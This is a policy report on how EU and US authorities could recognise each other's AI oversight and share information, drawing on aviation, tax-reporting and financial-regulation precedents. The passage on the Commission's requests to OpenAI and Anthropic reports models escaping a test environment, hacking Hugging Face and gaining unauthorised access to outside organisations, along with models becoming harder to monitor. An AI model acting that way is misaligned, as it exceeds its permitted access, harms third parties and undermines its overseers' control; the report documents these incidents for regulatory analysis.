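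The approvals did not settle matters for long. After trade talks collapsed in August, Trump claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years to protect Bombardier. The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) called this misleading and quoted an aviation academic who attributed the delays to Canada's rigorous process. In September Trump declared that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States. The company replied that it made its wings in Texas and bought from about 2,800 American suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier, which has an extensive US footprint* (2026). Reynolds' *Trump walks back threat to ban Bombardier sales in U.S* (2026) reported that Trump dropped the threat in October, speaking in Wichita, where Bombardier has a plant, and said he no longer saw the company as purely Canadian.

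In the MAX case, a host regulator withdrew its trust because the home regulator had missed a safety problem. In the Canadian case, the home regulator's government used access to its own market to get the regulator's certificates accepted abroad. AI disclosure could easily attract similar trade pressure, since American officials already treat European technology rules as a trade issue. If the AI Office had discretion to accept or refuse American documents, the US government could press it to accept them for reasons unrelated to their quality.

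### Did recognition fail?

There is a strong case that relying on the FAA's certificate spread the FAA's mistake to authorities around the world. EASA accepted findings about the MAX without knowing that the FAA had left important ones to Boeing or that the documents described an outdated version of MCAS. Verdier had warned that a host regulator cannot easily see how well the home regulator supervises. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the panel's report as a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority.

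The opposite reading is that the arrangement worked as intended. Its designers expected that one side might need to act alone, so the agreement allowed it. EASA reviewed the aircraft itself and set its own date for its return to service, but kept recognizing the thousands of routine approvals that had nothing to do with MCAS. Full European certification of every American aircraft would not have guaranteed safety either, because Boeing could have withheld the same information from a second regulator.

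Both readings are partly right, but about different periods. The safeguards worked well after March 10, 2019. They had done nothing in the 132 days between the crashes, when EASA had the same legal power to act but followed the FAA instead. They had also done nothing during certification, when a better-informed validator might have asked about the single sensor. The panel believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not say the same of foreign authorities, which had less access and less time.

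A right to withdraw trust is therefore worth having, but a host can use it only once it knows something is wrong. Two similar crashes of a new airliner gave regulators an unusually clear warning. A dangerous flaw in an AI model might do serious harm before any comparable warning appeared, or the warning might be visible only to the developer. If the AI Office relied on American assessments, it would need developers to tell it directly when a model's abilities or safeguards changed after the assessment, because the 737 MAX paperwork left out the change to MCAS.

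## Reporting once and letting governments exchange the data: FATCA and its successors

Since 2014, banks in about a hundred countries have reported their American customers' accounts to their own governments, which pass the data to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. The IRS therefore doesn't have to deal with each bank. An AI developer that must report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office might similarly want to file one report and have the authorities share it.

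### A report that banks could not legally send

The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income, even if they live abroad. Before 2010, the IRS had few ways to learn about foreign accounts that taxpayers did not report. In March of that year, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which required foreign banks and investment firms to identify accounts held by Americans and report them to the IRS. If a bank refused, American payers had to withhold 30% of certain payments to it, such as interest on American bonds, and few large banks could do without American securities.

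Privacy laws in their home countries prevented many banks from complying with FATCA. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. In its 2022 report *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance*, IRS officials recall that most countries would not let their banks give the IRS information about account holders. Those banks would have had to break the law at home or lose 30% of their American income.

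Governments resolved the conflict by agreement. The United States issued a joint statement with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in February 2012 and published a model agreement that summer. By the time withholding began in July 2014, dozens of countries had agreed on terms. The list in the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* now covers 113 jurisdictions, 102 of which have an agreement in force or in effect. The rest, including China, have signed one or agreed on its substance.

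American payers applied the sanction, withholding over $4 billion from non-participating institutions for the tax years 2014 to 2022, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026).

### From the bank to the IRS

Of these 113 countries, 99 use what the Treasury calls Model 1. A French bank, for example, registers with the IRS and checks its records for signs that a customer is American. Each year it sends the French tax authority each American customer's name, address and American taxpayer number, the account number and balance, and the income paid into the account. The French authority forwards this to the IRS within nine months of the end of the year.

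Under Article 4 of the Treasury's template, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), the United States then treats the bank as complying with FATCA if the bank and France meet their obligations. This has the legal effect of substituted compliance, but the United States gave up less than the SEC did for Canadian prospectuses. It accepted a different route for the report but kept most of its requirements for the report's contents.

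Enforcement also starts with the home authority. If the IRS finds errors, it notifies the French authority, which uses French law and penalties to correct them. If a bank's serious non-compliance continues for 18 months after the first notice, the United States treats the bank as non-participating, and it faces withholding again.

Under Model 2, which Japan, Hong Kong and Switzerland use, banks report directly to the IRS. The home government directs them to do so and supplies further information on request. Only 9% of the reports the IRS received for 2016 to 2019 came from Model 2 countries, compared with 87% from Model 1 countries. Switzerland has signed a Model 1 agreement to replace its existing one, but the change will not happen before 2028, according to KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026).

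Each file follows a common schema that specifies what data it may contain and how to arrange them. It passes through a secure portal called the International Data Exchange Service, and IRS software checks it and returns notices of any errors.

The template also restricts the data to tax purposes. Before the duty to exchange took effect, each government had to confirm in writing that the other could keep the information confidential and had working systems for sending it. The two sides had until September 30, 2015 to start exchanging data, or the agreement would end. AI regulators could copy this sequence, since it is much easier to inspect another authority's security before sending it a sensitive report than afterwards.

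### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) puts households' offshore wealth at about 7% of world GDP and says taxpayers failed to report more than 90% of it before the reforms. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), working with the G20, produced the Common Reporting Standard, which generalized FATCA's bilateral design.

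Under the Common Reporting Standard, a bank in Singapore, for example, identifies customers who are tax residents of other participating countries and reports their accounts to the Singaporean authority. The authority then sends each country the data on its own residents. The bank uses one set of definitions and files in one place, however many countries its customers are resident in. The standard is based on tax residence, whereas FATCA also covers American citizens who have lived abroad all their lives.

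According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi* (2025), 116 jurisdictions have begun automatic exchanges and 13 more have committed to do so by 2028. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. The OECD attributes at least €135 billion in additional revenue to voluntary disclosure programmes, offshore investigations and exchange of information in general, not just automatic exchange.

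The standard is enforced mainly through peer review. It has no withholding tax, but the EU does consider a country's record on exchange when it compiles its tax blacklist. Reviewers found that 97% of the 118 jurisdictions they assessed had laws fully or substantially in line with the standard. But when they assessed how the system worked in practice, they rated only 68 of 108 jurisdictions "on track", with 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. So governments can examine each other's enforcement if they agree to give each other access, even though Verdier thought enforcement was hard to see from abroad.

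The United States has not adopted the Common Reporting Standard. It already gets information about its taxpayers through FATCA, and adopting the standard would require it to collect much more from American banks about their foreign customers. The Obama administration asked Congress for the power to collect this information, but Congress did not grant it.

### What the United States sends back

Even under the reciprocal version of Model 1, the exchange is unequal. France sends the IRS the balances of Americans' accounts, the proceeds of investment sales and the names of Americans who control certain foreign entities. The IRS sends France the names of French residents with American accounts, the interest on their deposits, and their dividends and other income from American sources, but not their balances. The template also doesn't require the IRS to identify who controls an entity that holds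 an account, so a French resident whose American account is in the name of a Panamanian company might never appear in the data. Some countries signed a non-reciprocal version and receive nothing automatically.

In Article 6, the United States acknowledges the need for "equivalent levels" of exchange and commits to "advocating and supporting relevant legislation". Only the executive made that promise, and Congress was free to ignore it. Partner countries had little leverage to insist on more, because without an agreement their banks would face withholding. The EU should therefore be wary of an AI arrangement that depends on an American agency's promise to seek new powers. It would be safer to exchange only what each authority can already collect and send.

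### Poor data and few investigations

The IRS needs a taxpayer number to match a bank's report with a customer's tax return. TIGTA found that 56% of the 34 million reports for 2016 to 2019 had an invalid number or none at all. In 2019 GAO, Congress's audit office, had blamed missing and inaccurate numbers for the IRS's difficulties. Many banks had never collected the numbers from existing customers, and the IRS gave banks in Model 1 countries several years to collect them. When reports contained errors, the IRS notified the banks' home tax authorities but did not penalise the banks.

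Other fields were unreliable too. In the 2022 audit, the IRS could not supply accurate account balances because of currency conversion errors and misplaced decimal points. The 2026 audit concerned 405 people with very large foreign accounts who had apparently failed to declare them. Their reported balances totaled nearly $6.2 trillion, with three people accounting for almost $6 trillion. No individual has that much money, so those three balances are almost certainly errors, and TIGTA excluded them when it calculated an average.

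The IRS examined 12 of the 405 and assessed additional tax or penalties on five of them, including $39.7 million in tax. It sent letters to 241 others, but most of the letters did not require a reply. Officials attributed this to limited resources and competing priorities. By 2024 the agency had spent about $683 million on FATCA, which Congress's tax staff had originally expected to raise $8.7 billion by 2020.

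People may declare their accounts because they know that banks will report them, and a count of examinations would miss that revenue, so these figures do not prove that FATCA failed. But nobody knows how much of that revenue there is, and the IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to measure FATCA's effect on compliance. It had earlier told the auditors that FATCA was a data source and not a compliance programme.

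An AI regulator would receive far fewer reports, but it could easily have the same matching problem. If California and the AI Office each received a report about the same incident, they would need a shared incident number and an exact name for the model version to match the two reports. They would also need staff with time to read them.

### The Belgian challenge

The agreements removed the conflict with national privacy law but did not settle whether the transfers comply with EU law. Many of the complaints about the transfers come from "accidental Americans", US citizens who were usually born in the United States but have lived elsewhere since childhood.

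In 2023 Belgium's data protection authority prohibited the finance ministry from sending their data to the IRS. A Brussels court annulled the decision that December because the authority had not adequately explained why it rejected its own inspectors' finding that the transfers were lawful, according to Agence Europe. The authority reconsidered and prohibited the transfers again in April 2025. Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers* lists proportionality, transparency and international transfers among the grounds. According to EY's *Belgium*, the authority gave the government a year to make the system comply before the ban took effect.

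The ministry appealed again, and the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025) records that the court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in December. Several concern the basic design of the data exchange. The referring court asks, in the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026), whether a country may send data on every American's account without first selecting those that pose a risk of tax avoidance, and without limiting how long the IRS keeps the data. It also asks whether the United States' failure to fully reciprocate affects the legality of the transfers.

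The court must also consider how far an old agreement is exempt from newer law. Article 96 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, preserves international agreements that member states made before May 24, 2016, if the agreements complied with EU law at the time. The Belgian court asked whether a government can rely on that exemption indefinitely without trying to renegotiate the agreement.

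By contrast, Dutch and French courts ruled in FATCA's favour in 2026, according to *European Court to Decide Whether FATCA Violates Privacy Law* by Greenback Tax Services, a company that prepares Americans' tax returns. The European court's answers would bind courts in every member state.

AI incident reports should raise this problem less often, because most of what a regulator needs to know is about a model and a company. But some reports would contain users' conversations or details about victims, and Article 96 would not cover a new agreement. A common form should leave personal data out of the automatic exchange and let the receiving authority request it in the few cases where it matters.

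### The 2026 minimum-tax arrangement

In January 2026, other countries agreed to accept American tax rules in place of part of their own, after the United States threatened to retaliate.

The dispute concerned the 15% global minimum tax on large multinational companies, known as Pillar Two. Suppose an American company's subsidiary pays only 5% tax in some country. That country can collect the missing 10 percentage points through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the "income inclusion rule" lets a country where the subsidiary's parent company is based collect the difference. If neither country does, the "undertaxed profits rule" lets other countries where the group operates collect it. Under these rules, European governments could have taxed American companies on profits earned elsewhere, including in the United States.

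In 2025 American lawmakers proposed a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* reports that they dropped it from that year's budget bill as part of a June deal between the United States and the other G7 countries. The wider group of countries that negotiates international tax rules through the OECD then released the "side-by-side" package on January 5, 2026.

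For financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026, the package lets groups with an American parent choose to have the top-up tax on their operations at home and abroad treated as zero under both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that domestic top-up taxes still apply to these groups. They must still file the standard information return, although they can leave out one part of it (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026). Other countries may ask to have their own tax systems assessed, but at the start of 2026 only the United States qualified.

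The accounting firm Grant Thornton says the arrangement will "effectively deem the U.S. tax system compliant". This does not look like the result of an ordinary comparability assessment. American law taxes companies' foreign profits partly on a worldwide average, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another, while Pillar Two calculates the tax country by country to prevent such offsetting. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the package as mainly a response to American concerns, in exchange for which other countries received a renewed commitment to the priority of domestic top-up taxes.

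Those countries did keep the power to tax profits earned on their own territory, and they still receive the information return. If the EU came under similar pressure to accept American AI rules, it could try for comparable terms, giving up some of its requirements for how developers manage risk but still insisting on reports about models sold in Europe. Calling such a deal a trade concession would be more honest than formally declaring that the two regimes achieve the same results.

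### One incident report for several regulators

Suppose thieves steal the San Francisco company's model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In a system based on Model 1, the company would file one common form with California's Office of Emergency Services, which would forward it to the AI Office and the other states. Each authority would treat the California filing as satisfying its own reporting requirement.

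Governments would have to pass on AI incident reports much faster than they pass on tax data. They have nine months to send bank data, but some AI incidents must be reported within a day or a few days. California would have to forward reports automatically, before anyone had reviewed them, and the authorities would have to agree that the developer met its deadline by filing with California on time, even if the transfer then failed.

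A design closer to Model 2 would probably work better for the first report, with the developer sending the same form to every authority at once. Tax authorities needed Model 1 because privacy laws stopped banks from reporting directly to the IRS, but a developer can generally report its own incident directly to EU authorities. The developer would still write only one report, and no authority would depend on another to forward an urgent warning. Exchange between governments would remain useful for follow-up findings and for incidents that a developer had to report to only one of them.

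Either design would need governments to agree on it, and they have less reason to agree than they had with FATCA. Regulators can fine a developer that fails to report an incident, but there is no sanction like FATCA's 30% withholding tax, which gave other governments an urgent reason to negotiate. An agreement would only spare AI developers some paperwork about incidents they hope will be rare.

AI incident data are also less uniform than bank account data. Account balances are clearly defined, and the IRS still received millions of faulty reports. An AI incident report is mostly a narrative, and a developer may have to judge whether a model's strange behaviour counts as an incident under laws that define the term differently. A common form could standardise the date, the model version, the kind of harm and whether the danger is continuing, but two companies could still describe a loss of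 control differently.

The American states and the AI Office also have no secure channel like the tax portal. SB 53 allows California's authorities to pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign regulators, and the AI Act has its own confidentiality rules. Security matters more for incident reports than for most bank data because, while a leaked account balance harms one customer, a leaked report might show people how to get around a model's safeguards.

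The OECD has supplied part of a common format. Its February 2025 paper *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, most of them optional. They include what happened and when, which system was involved, who was harmed and how severely. The OECD drew on its system for classifying AI, a public database of AI incidents, its product-recall portal and its monitor of incidents in the news.

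This origin makes the framework good for comparing incidents across countries and industries, from a biased hiring tool to a faulty medical device. It is less suited to an emergency at a frontier developer. Regulators would probably have to add questions about which safeguards failed, whether stolen weights are still in circulation and what the developer has done to contain the damage. They would also need a way to link later updates to the first report, something the IRS's system could not do reliably until 2018. The framework is voluntary and creates neither a duty to report nor a channel for doing so, so for now regulators could best use it as the shared first page of their own forms.

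## Why recognition depends on supervisors sharing information

A common incident form collects only the facts that regulators decided in advance to ask for. After an incident they have further questions, and a regulator that relies on a foreign supervisor may need that supervisor to answer them. Regulators usually set the terms for this in a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding agreement to share information and help each other supervise. The SEC had one with Canadian regulators three years before it accepted Canadian prospectuses, and it would not accept German swap rules without one.

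### What supervisors promise each other

Securities regulators around the world share information under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002). Suppose the French regulator suspects that someone traded on inside information through a broker in Singapore. It writes to the Singaporean regulator with the facts, the help it wants and the laws the trader may have broken. The Singaporean regulator is supposed to hand over what it has on file. If that isn't enough, it makes the broker produce records showing who controlled the account and when each trade took place, and it can question witnesses.

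Singapore's regulator cannot refuse to help on the ground that the trading would have been legal in Singapore. It may refuse if helping would break its own law, if it has already started a criminal case against the same people on the same facts, or on grounds of public or essential national interest. If it refuses, it must give its reasons.

The French regulator can use the material for the investigation it described, including in a public court case, but needs consent to use it for unrelated purposes. If someone with legal authority demands the documents, the French regulator must warn Singapore before complying and claim any exemption that applies. The signatories also agree to volunteer information that would probably help another regulator.

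Because the memorandum is not legally binding, IOSCO is strict about who may sign it. An applicant fills in a questionnaire identifying the law that lets it do each thing the memorandum requires, and a team of other regulators checks the answers. A regulator without the necessary powers cannot sign, but IOSCO can list it as committed to seeking them. IOSCO can also remove a signatory that has become unwilling or unable to help.

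The IOSCO text is mainly for investigating suspected offences, but a host that relies on another authority's day-to-day supervision needs to hear about problems before it suspects an offence. In January 2021 ESMA and the CFTC signed a memorandum for this purpose, covering certain American clearing houses that the EU had agreed to recognise after the dispute over margin. ESMA has no direct power over these clearing houses and relies fully on the CFTC to supervise them.

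Under the *Enhanced Memorandum of Understanding* between ESMA and the CFTC, each authority tries to tell the other "as soon as practicable" about events that could threaten a clearing house's stability, breaches of its obligations, enforcement action and material changes in the law. The authority holding the information decides what is material. This is hard to avoid, since the other authority can't judge an event it hasn't heard of, but it means ESMA may not learn of a problem that the CFTC misses or thinks minor. EASA relied on the FAA in the same way with the 737 MAX.

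ESMA can observe some of the CFTC's supervision directly. Its officials may join a CFTC examination of a clearing house if the CFTC does not object. They can question managers, and the CFTC gives them its final report. ESMA may make other visits only in exceptional circumstances and with the CFTC's prior agreement. If ESMA needs to pass confidential information to certain national regulators or central banks, it must give the CFTC 15 business days' written notice and assurances about how the recipients will protect the information. It needs the CFTC's written consent to share the information with anyone else. In an emergency, the CFTC takes the lead and consults ESMA.

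The CFTC has a practical reason to keep cooperating with ESMA, even though no court would enforce their memorandum and either authority can leave it on 30 days' notice. EMIR, the EU's derivatives law, makes a cooperation arrangement a condition of recognising a foreign clearing house. If the CFTC stopped cooperating, ESMA could report this to the European Commission, which could review its equivalence decision. If the memorandum ended without a timely replacement, ESMA would consider withdrawing recognition from the US clearing houses.

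The EU could write the same condition into any decision to accept American AI documents. It might be less willing to rely fully on the home supervisor, as ESMA does for some clearing houses. EU law allows that only for clearing houses that are not systemically important to Europe, and the AI Act treats most of the models covered by California's statute as posing systemic risk.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

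In 2016 IOSCO produced an enhanced memorandum that added further powers, including the power to obtain auditors' working papers. The United States and China were then in a long dispute over such papers.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, inspects firms that audit companies on American markets, wherever the firms are based. Its inspectors read an audit firm's working papers to see whether the firm properly checked the company's accounts. For years Chinese authorities did not allow full inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though companies audited by those firms sold shares in New York.

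The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. If so, the SEC must require companies that use those auditors to disclose this in their annual reports. If the obstruction lasts two consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in the companies' shares. The limit was three years until Congress shortened it in December 2022.

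On December 16, 2021, the PCAOB (2021) found that Chinese authorities were preventing complete inspections of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The two sides signed an access agreement the following August, and PCAOB staff spent September to November in Hong Kong testing it, according to the National Law Review. The PCAOB chose to inspect KPMG's mainland firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong without consulting the Chinese government. TMTPost reports that its inspectors saw complete working papers and interviewed the firms' staff directly. On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding.

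The PCAOB (2022) credited the Act with giving it the leverage to obtain access. The timing supports this claim, since years of talks had failed and the agreement came 20 months after the Act, although an agency would naturally praise a law that strengthened it. However, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have made it easier for China to open the remaining files.

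The access led to real supervision. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records the first inspection reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023, and fines of $7.9 million on three China-based firms and four individuals that November. But the Act remains in place, and if China obstructs inspections again, a new finding would restart the countdown to a trading ban.

The sanction falls on companies that may have no power to release the files themselves, in the hope that their government will allow access to protect them. An EU decision on AI could use a milder version. If an American authority refused to share information, American developers would lose recognition and have to submit everything to the AI Office again. That seems fair, since the AI Office would no longer have grounds to rely on the American authority. But it would give the EU much less leverage than a trading ban, because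 extra paperwork would not keep a developer out of the European market.

### When the AI Office may share a company's secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information it obtains under the Act, such as intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The Act applies the same protection to information that providers of general-purpose models submit.

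The fifth paragraph, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must be necessary and must comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

So the AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement, but not an amendment to the AI Act, before it could show California's Office of Emergency Services the San Francisco company's Model Report. The arrangement could be multilateral, so all three states could join it. But Article 78 does not oblige the AI Office to share anything, and American law would determine what the states could send back.

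It is also unclear which American bodies qualify as regulatory authorities. New York's Department of Financial Services clearly does, but CAISI tests models without regulating anyone. In California, the emergency office receives reports and the attorney general enforces the statute. A broad reading of the term could cover any public body with a formal role in supervising developers, but the Commission might hesitate to rely on that reading because a mistake would expose a company's trade secrets.

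### What the AI institutes share

Government AI institutes currently cooperate mainly on how to test models. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed in a memorandum that their institutes would develop tests together, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. Later that year the two institutes (the American one became CAISI in 2025) jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This shows that two governments can work together on an unreleased model if its developer gives both access.

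The EU and the United States made a looser commitment that same month, announcing a dialogue between the AI Office and the American institute to exchange scientific information on subjects such as benchmarks and risks. In November 2024 both joined the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, along with the United Kingdom and seven other countries. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The first exercise used a Meta model that anyone could download, so no company had to trust several governments with confidential material.

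None of these three arrangements obliges the AI Office or an American body to share documents with the other. A dialogue about benchmarks also does not meet Article 78's requirement for a confidentiality arrangement.

Weak information sharing is common elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assessed 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI risks as of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the clearest gaps. The assessment used public information, so it would have missed any confidential channels between governments.

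### The Commission asks the companies directly

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties to assess and limit that risk. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

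The Commission then questioned two companies about specific incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which describes Euronews' reporting, the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. By October it had sent both companies formal requests.

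In November it emerged that the Commission had asked the companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

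A cooperating American supervisor might have answered some of these questions. If the companies had reported the July incidents to California, for example, the AI Office could have compared what they told each authority, but California would have been less able to identify the European organisations affected.

There is a good argument that the AI Office doesn't need this help. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. According to the European Commission, providers already send the Office incident reports, frameworks and Model Reports through a secure platform. ESMA and the CFTC also kept their rights to obtain information directly from firms, so a memorandum would not prevent the AI Office from using its own powers.

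But a developer's answers are still its own account of itself. An open letter described by Uuk urges the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the developers. An American file would help with verification only if the authority had checked some of its contents. California's reports also come from the developers, so results from CAISI's own tests would probably be more useful to the AI Office.

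Information from American authorities might matter most where the AI Office's own powers are uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the July incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during testing. California's statute expressly covers risks from internal use, so its authorities may be entitled to information that the AI Office cannot demand. But under its memorandum, ESMA may use confidential information from the CFTC only to check compliance with European law, unless the CFTC agrees to another purpose. Under a similar memorandum, the AI Office would need California's permission to use the state's file on an incident that European law did not cover.

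### Obstacles to a transatlantic memorandum

Some of the most useful American information may be classified. CAISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons, and detailed results could help an attacker. The EU and the United States have had an agreement since 2007 to protect classified information they exchange, but it doesn't oblige either side to share any. CAISI could tell the AI Office that a model had crossed a danger threshold without revealing how it knew, but the AI Office would then have to take the conclusion on trust.

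Officials could also read a sensitive file on site instead of having it sent abroad. Article 78 already requires something similar for certain high-risk AI systems built by police and immigration authorities. The technical documentation stays on the authorities' premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may access it.

Trade secrets are an easier problem, because financial regulators routinely exchange them, as do the FDA and its European counterparts. According to an Oxford Law Blogs analysis (2025), Article 78 favours secrecy in practice, even though confidentiality is not supposed to hinder enforcement. The AI Office would also want to know whether Americans could use public-records laws to obtain documents it shared. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and risk summaries from California's public-records law, but the exemption does not clearly cover a file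 sent by a foreign regulator.

A different difficulty is that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, who might give it less access if they expected the results to reach a European authority that could fine them. A regulator can compel a company to answer and then share the answer with a foreign counterpart, as IOSCO requires its signatories to do. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two senators introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 a day. Such a board would be a more natural partner for the AI Office, but the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

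Until then, a developer could authorise CAISI to send a particular test report to the AI Office. This would require much less negotiation than a general right to information. But the developer could withhold unfavourable results, so the AI Office should ask for consent before the test begins.

The state agencies all have legal duties to collect information, but their experience of supervision differs. New York's financial regulator already oversees the local branches of foreign banks and deals with their home supervisors. California's and Illinois's emergency agencies have had much less reason to do this kind of work. IOSCO's entry procedure would suit the state agencies well. The AI Office could draft one text, ask each state to identify the law that lets it carry out each promise, and admit each state when it qualifies. A later section discusses the limits American law places on states'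 agreements with foreign bodies.

The first information-sharing arrangement could require little more than notice. A US state would tell the AI Office when a developer reported an incident involving a named model, and the AI Office would do the same for the state. Each could then use its own powers to get the details from the developer. Neither would have to hand over a confidential report, though both would still need legal authority to disclose that one existed.

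## How the EU grants equivalence and takes it away

In June 2019 the European Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse, although it had twice found that Swiss rules met every European condition. The Commission wanted Switzerland to conclude a treaty that was mostly about matters other than stock exchanges. EU financial law gives the Commission wide discretion over equivalence decisions, including when to end them.

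### From a clause in a law to a decision

The European Commission can adopt an equivalence decision only if an EU law contains a clause allowing it. The Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (July 2019) reports about 40 such clauses in 17 financial laws. The Commission had used them to adopt more than 280 decisions for over 30 countries. Agence Europe's *Equivalence system for third country rules works but could be more consistent* had reported 212 decisions in 2017.

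Each decision covers only the subject of the legal clause it is made under, so the Commission can accept a country's clearing houses without accepting its stock exchanges. Some decisions let foreign firms serve European clients without opening a branch, while others let European banks hold less capital against their business in the country concerned.

According to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*, officials must check that the foreign rules are legally binding, that authorities supervise them effectively and that they achieve the same results as the EU's. The EU's banking, securities markets or insurance agency usually gives technical advice, and the foreign authorities help explain how their system works. The Commission now generally publishes a draft for 30 days of comment. If the decision is an implementing act, as it was for the Swiss exchanges, the Commission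 also consults a committee of member states before adopting it.

Like the American agencies, the Commission compares outcomes. But it expects stronger assurances from "high-impact" countries, whose firms or markets Europeans use heavily, because misjudging one of them would do more damage. The United States would surely be a high-impact country for frontier AI.

The Commission does not have to assess a country's rules, or grant equivalence if they pass the test. It also considers sanctions, money laundering, tax policy, other foreign policy priorities and how the country treats European firms. It can recognise part of a regime, attach conditions or set an expiry date. In 2025, for instance, it renewed its provisional acceptance of Brazilian, Japanese and Mexican solvency rules for insurers.

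The three EU agencies then monitor the countries granted equivalence. The EBA (2025), the banking agency, follows changes in their rules, enforcement and markets, and summarises its findings in a confidential report to the EU institutions. Officials can also visit, as the insurance agency did in Bermuda. If a foreign authority is slow to share information about new laws or supervisory practice, the Commission can start a review for that reason alone. After a review, the Commission can withdraw equivalence unilaterally. It may allow a transition period, but in 2019 it did not commit to one.

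### The Swiss stock exchanges

From January 3, 2018, EU law required investment firms to trade most shares on European venues or on foreign ones that the Commission had recognised. The shares of Switzerland's largest companies traded both in Zurich and on European platforms, so without recognition, EU banks and brokers would have had to stop trading them on the Swiss exchanges, the main market for those shares.

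The European Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges on December 21, 2017, less than two weeks before the requirement took effect. EU law set four conditions: Swiss authorities had to license and supervise the exchanges, the exchanges needed clear rules for admitting shares, listed companies had to keep investors informed, and Swiss law had to prevent insider dealing and market manipulation. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) checked Swiss law against each condition and found that it met all four.

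The decision would nevertheless expire after one year unless the Commission extended it. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission would look in particular at progress towards an "institutional" agreement with Switzerland. Switzerland is not an EU member, and about 120 bilateral agreements govern its relations with the EU. The two sides had been negotiating since 2014 over a common framework for interpreting and updating these agreements.

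A draft leaked in November 2017 contained neither the time limit nor the link to the treaty. In *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch*, the Swiss think tank foraus called the final version a "political power play" and said that no earlier EU equivalence decision had referred explicitly to political issues. The European Commission (2017) replied that Switzerland's unusually close commercial ties with the EU required a special framework, and that the Swiss government itself intended to conclude the agreement by the end of 2018.

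By December 2018 negotiators had a full draft of the treaty, but the Swiss government wanted to consult the public until the following spring. Eleven days before recognition was due to expire, the European Commission extended it for six months. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) repeated the finding that Switzerland met all four conditions, and gave progress on the treaty as the main reason for the new expiry date of June 30, 2019.

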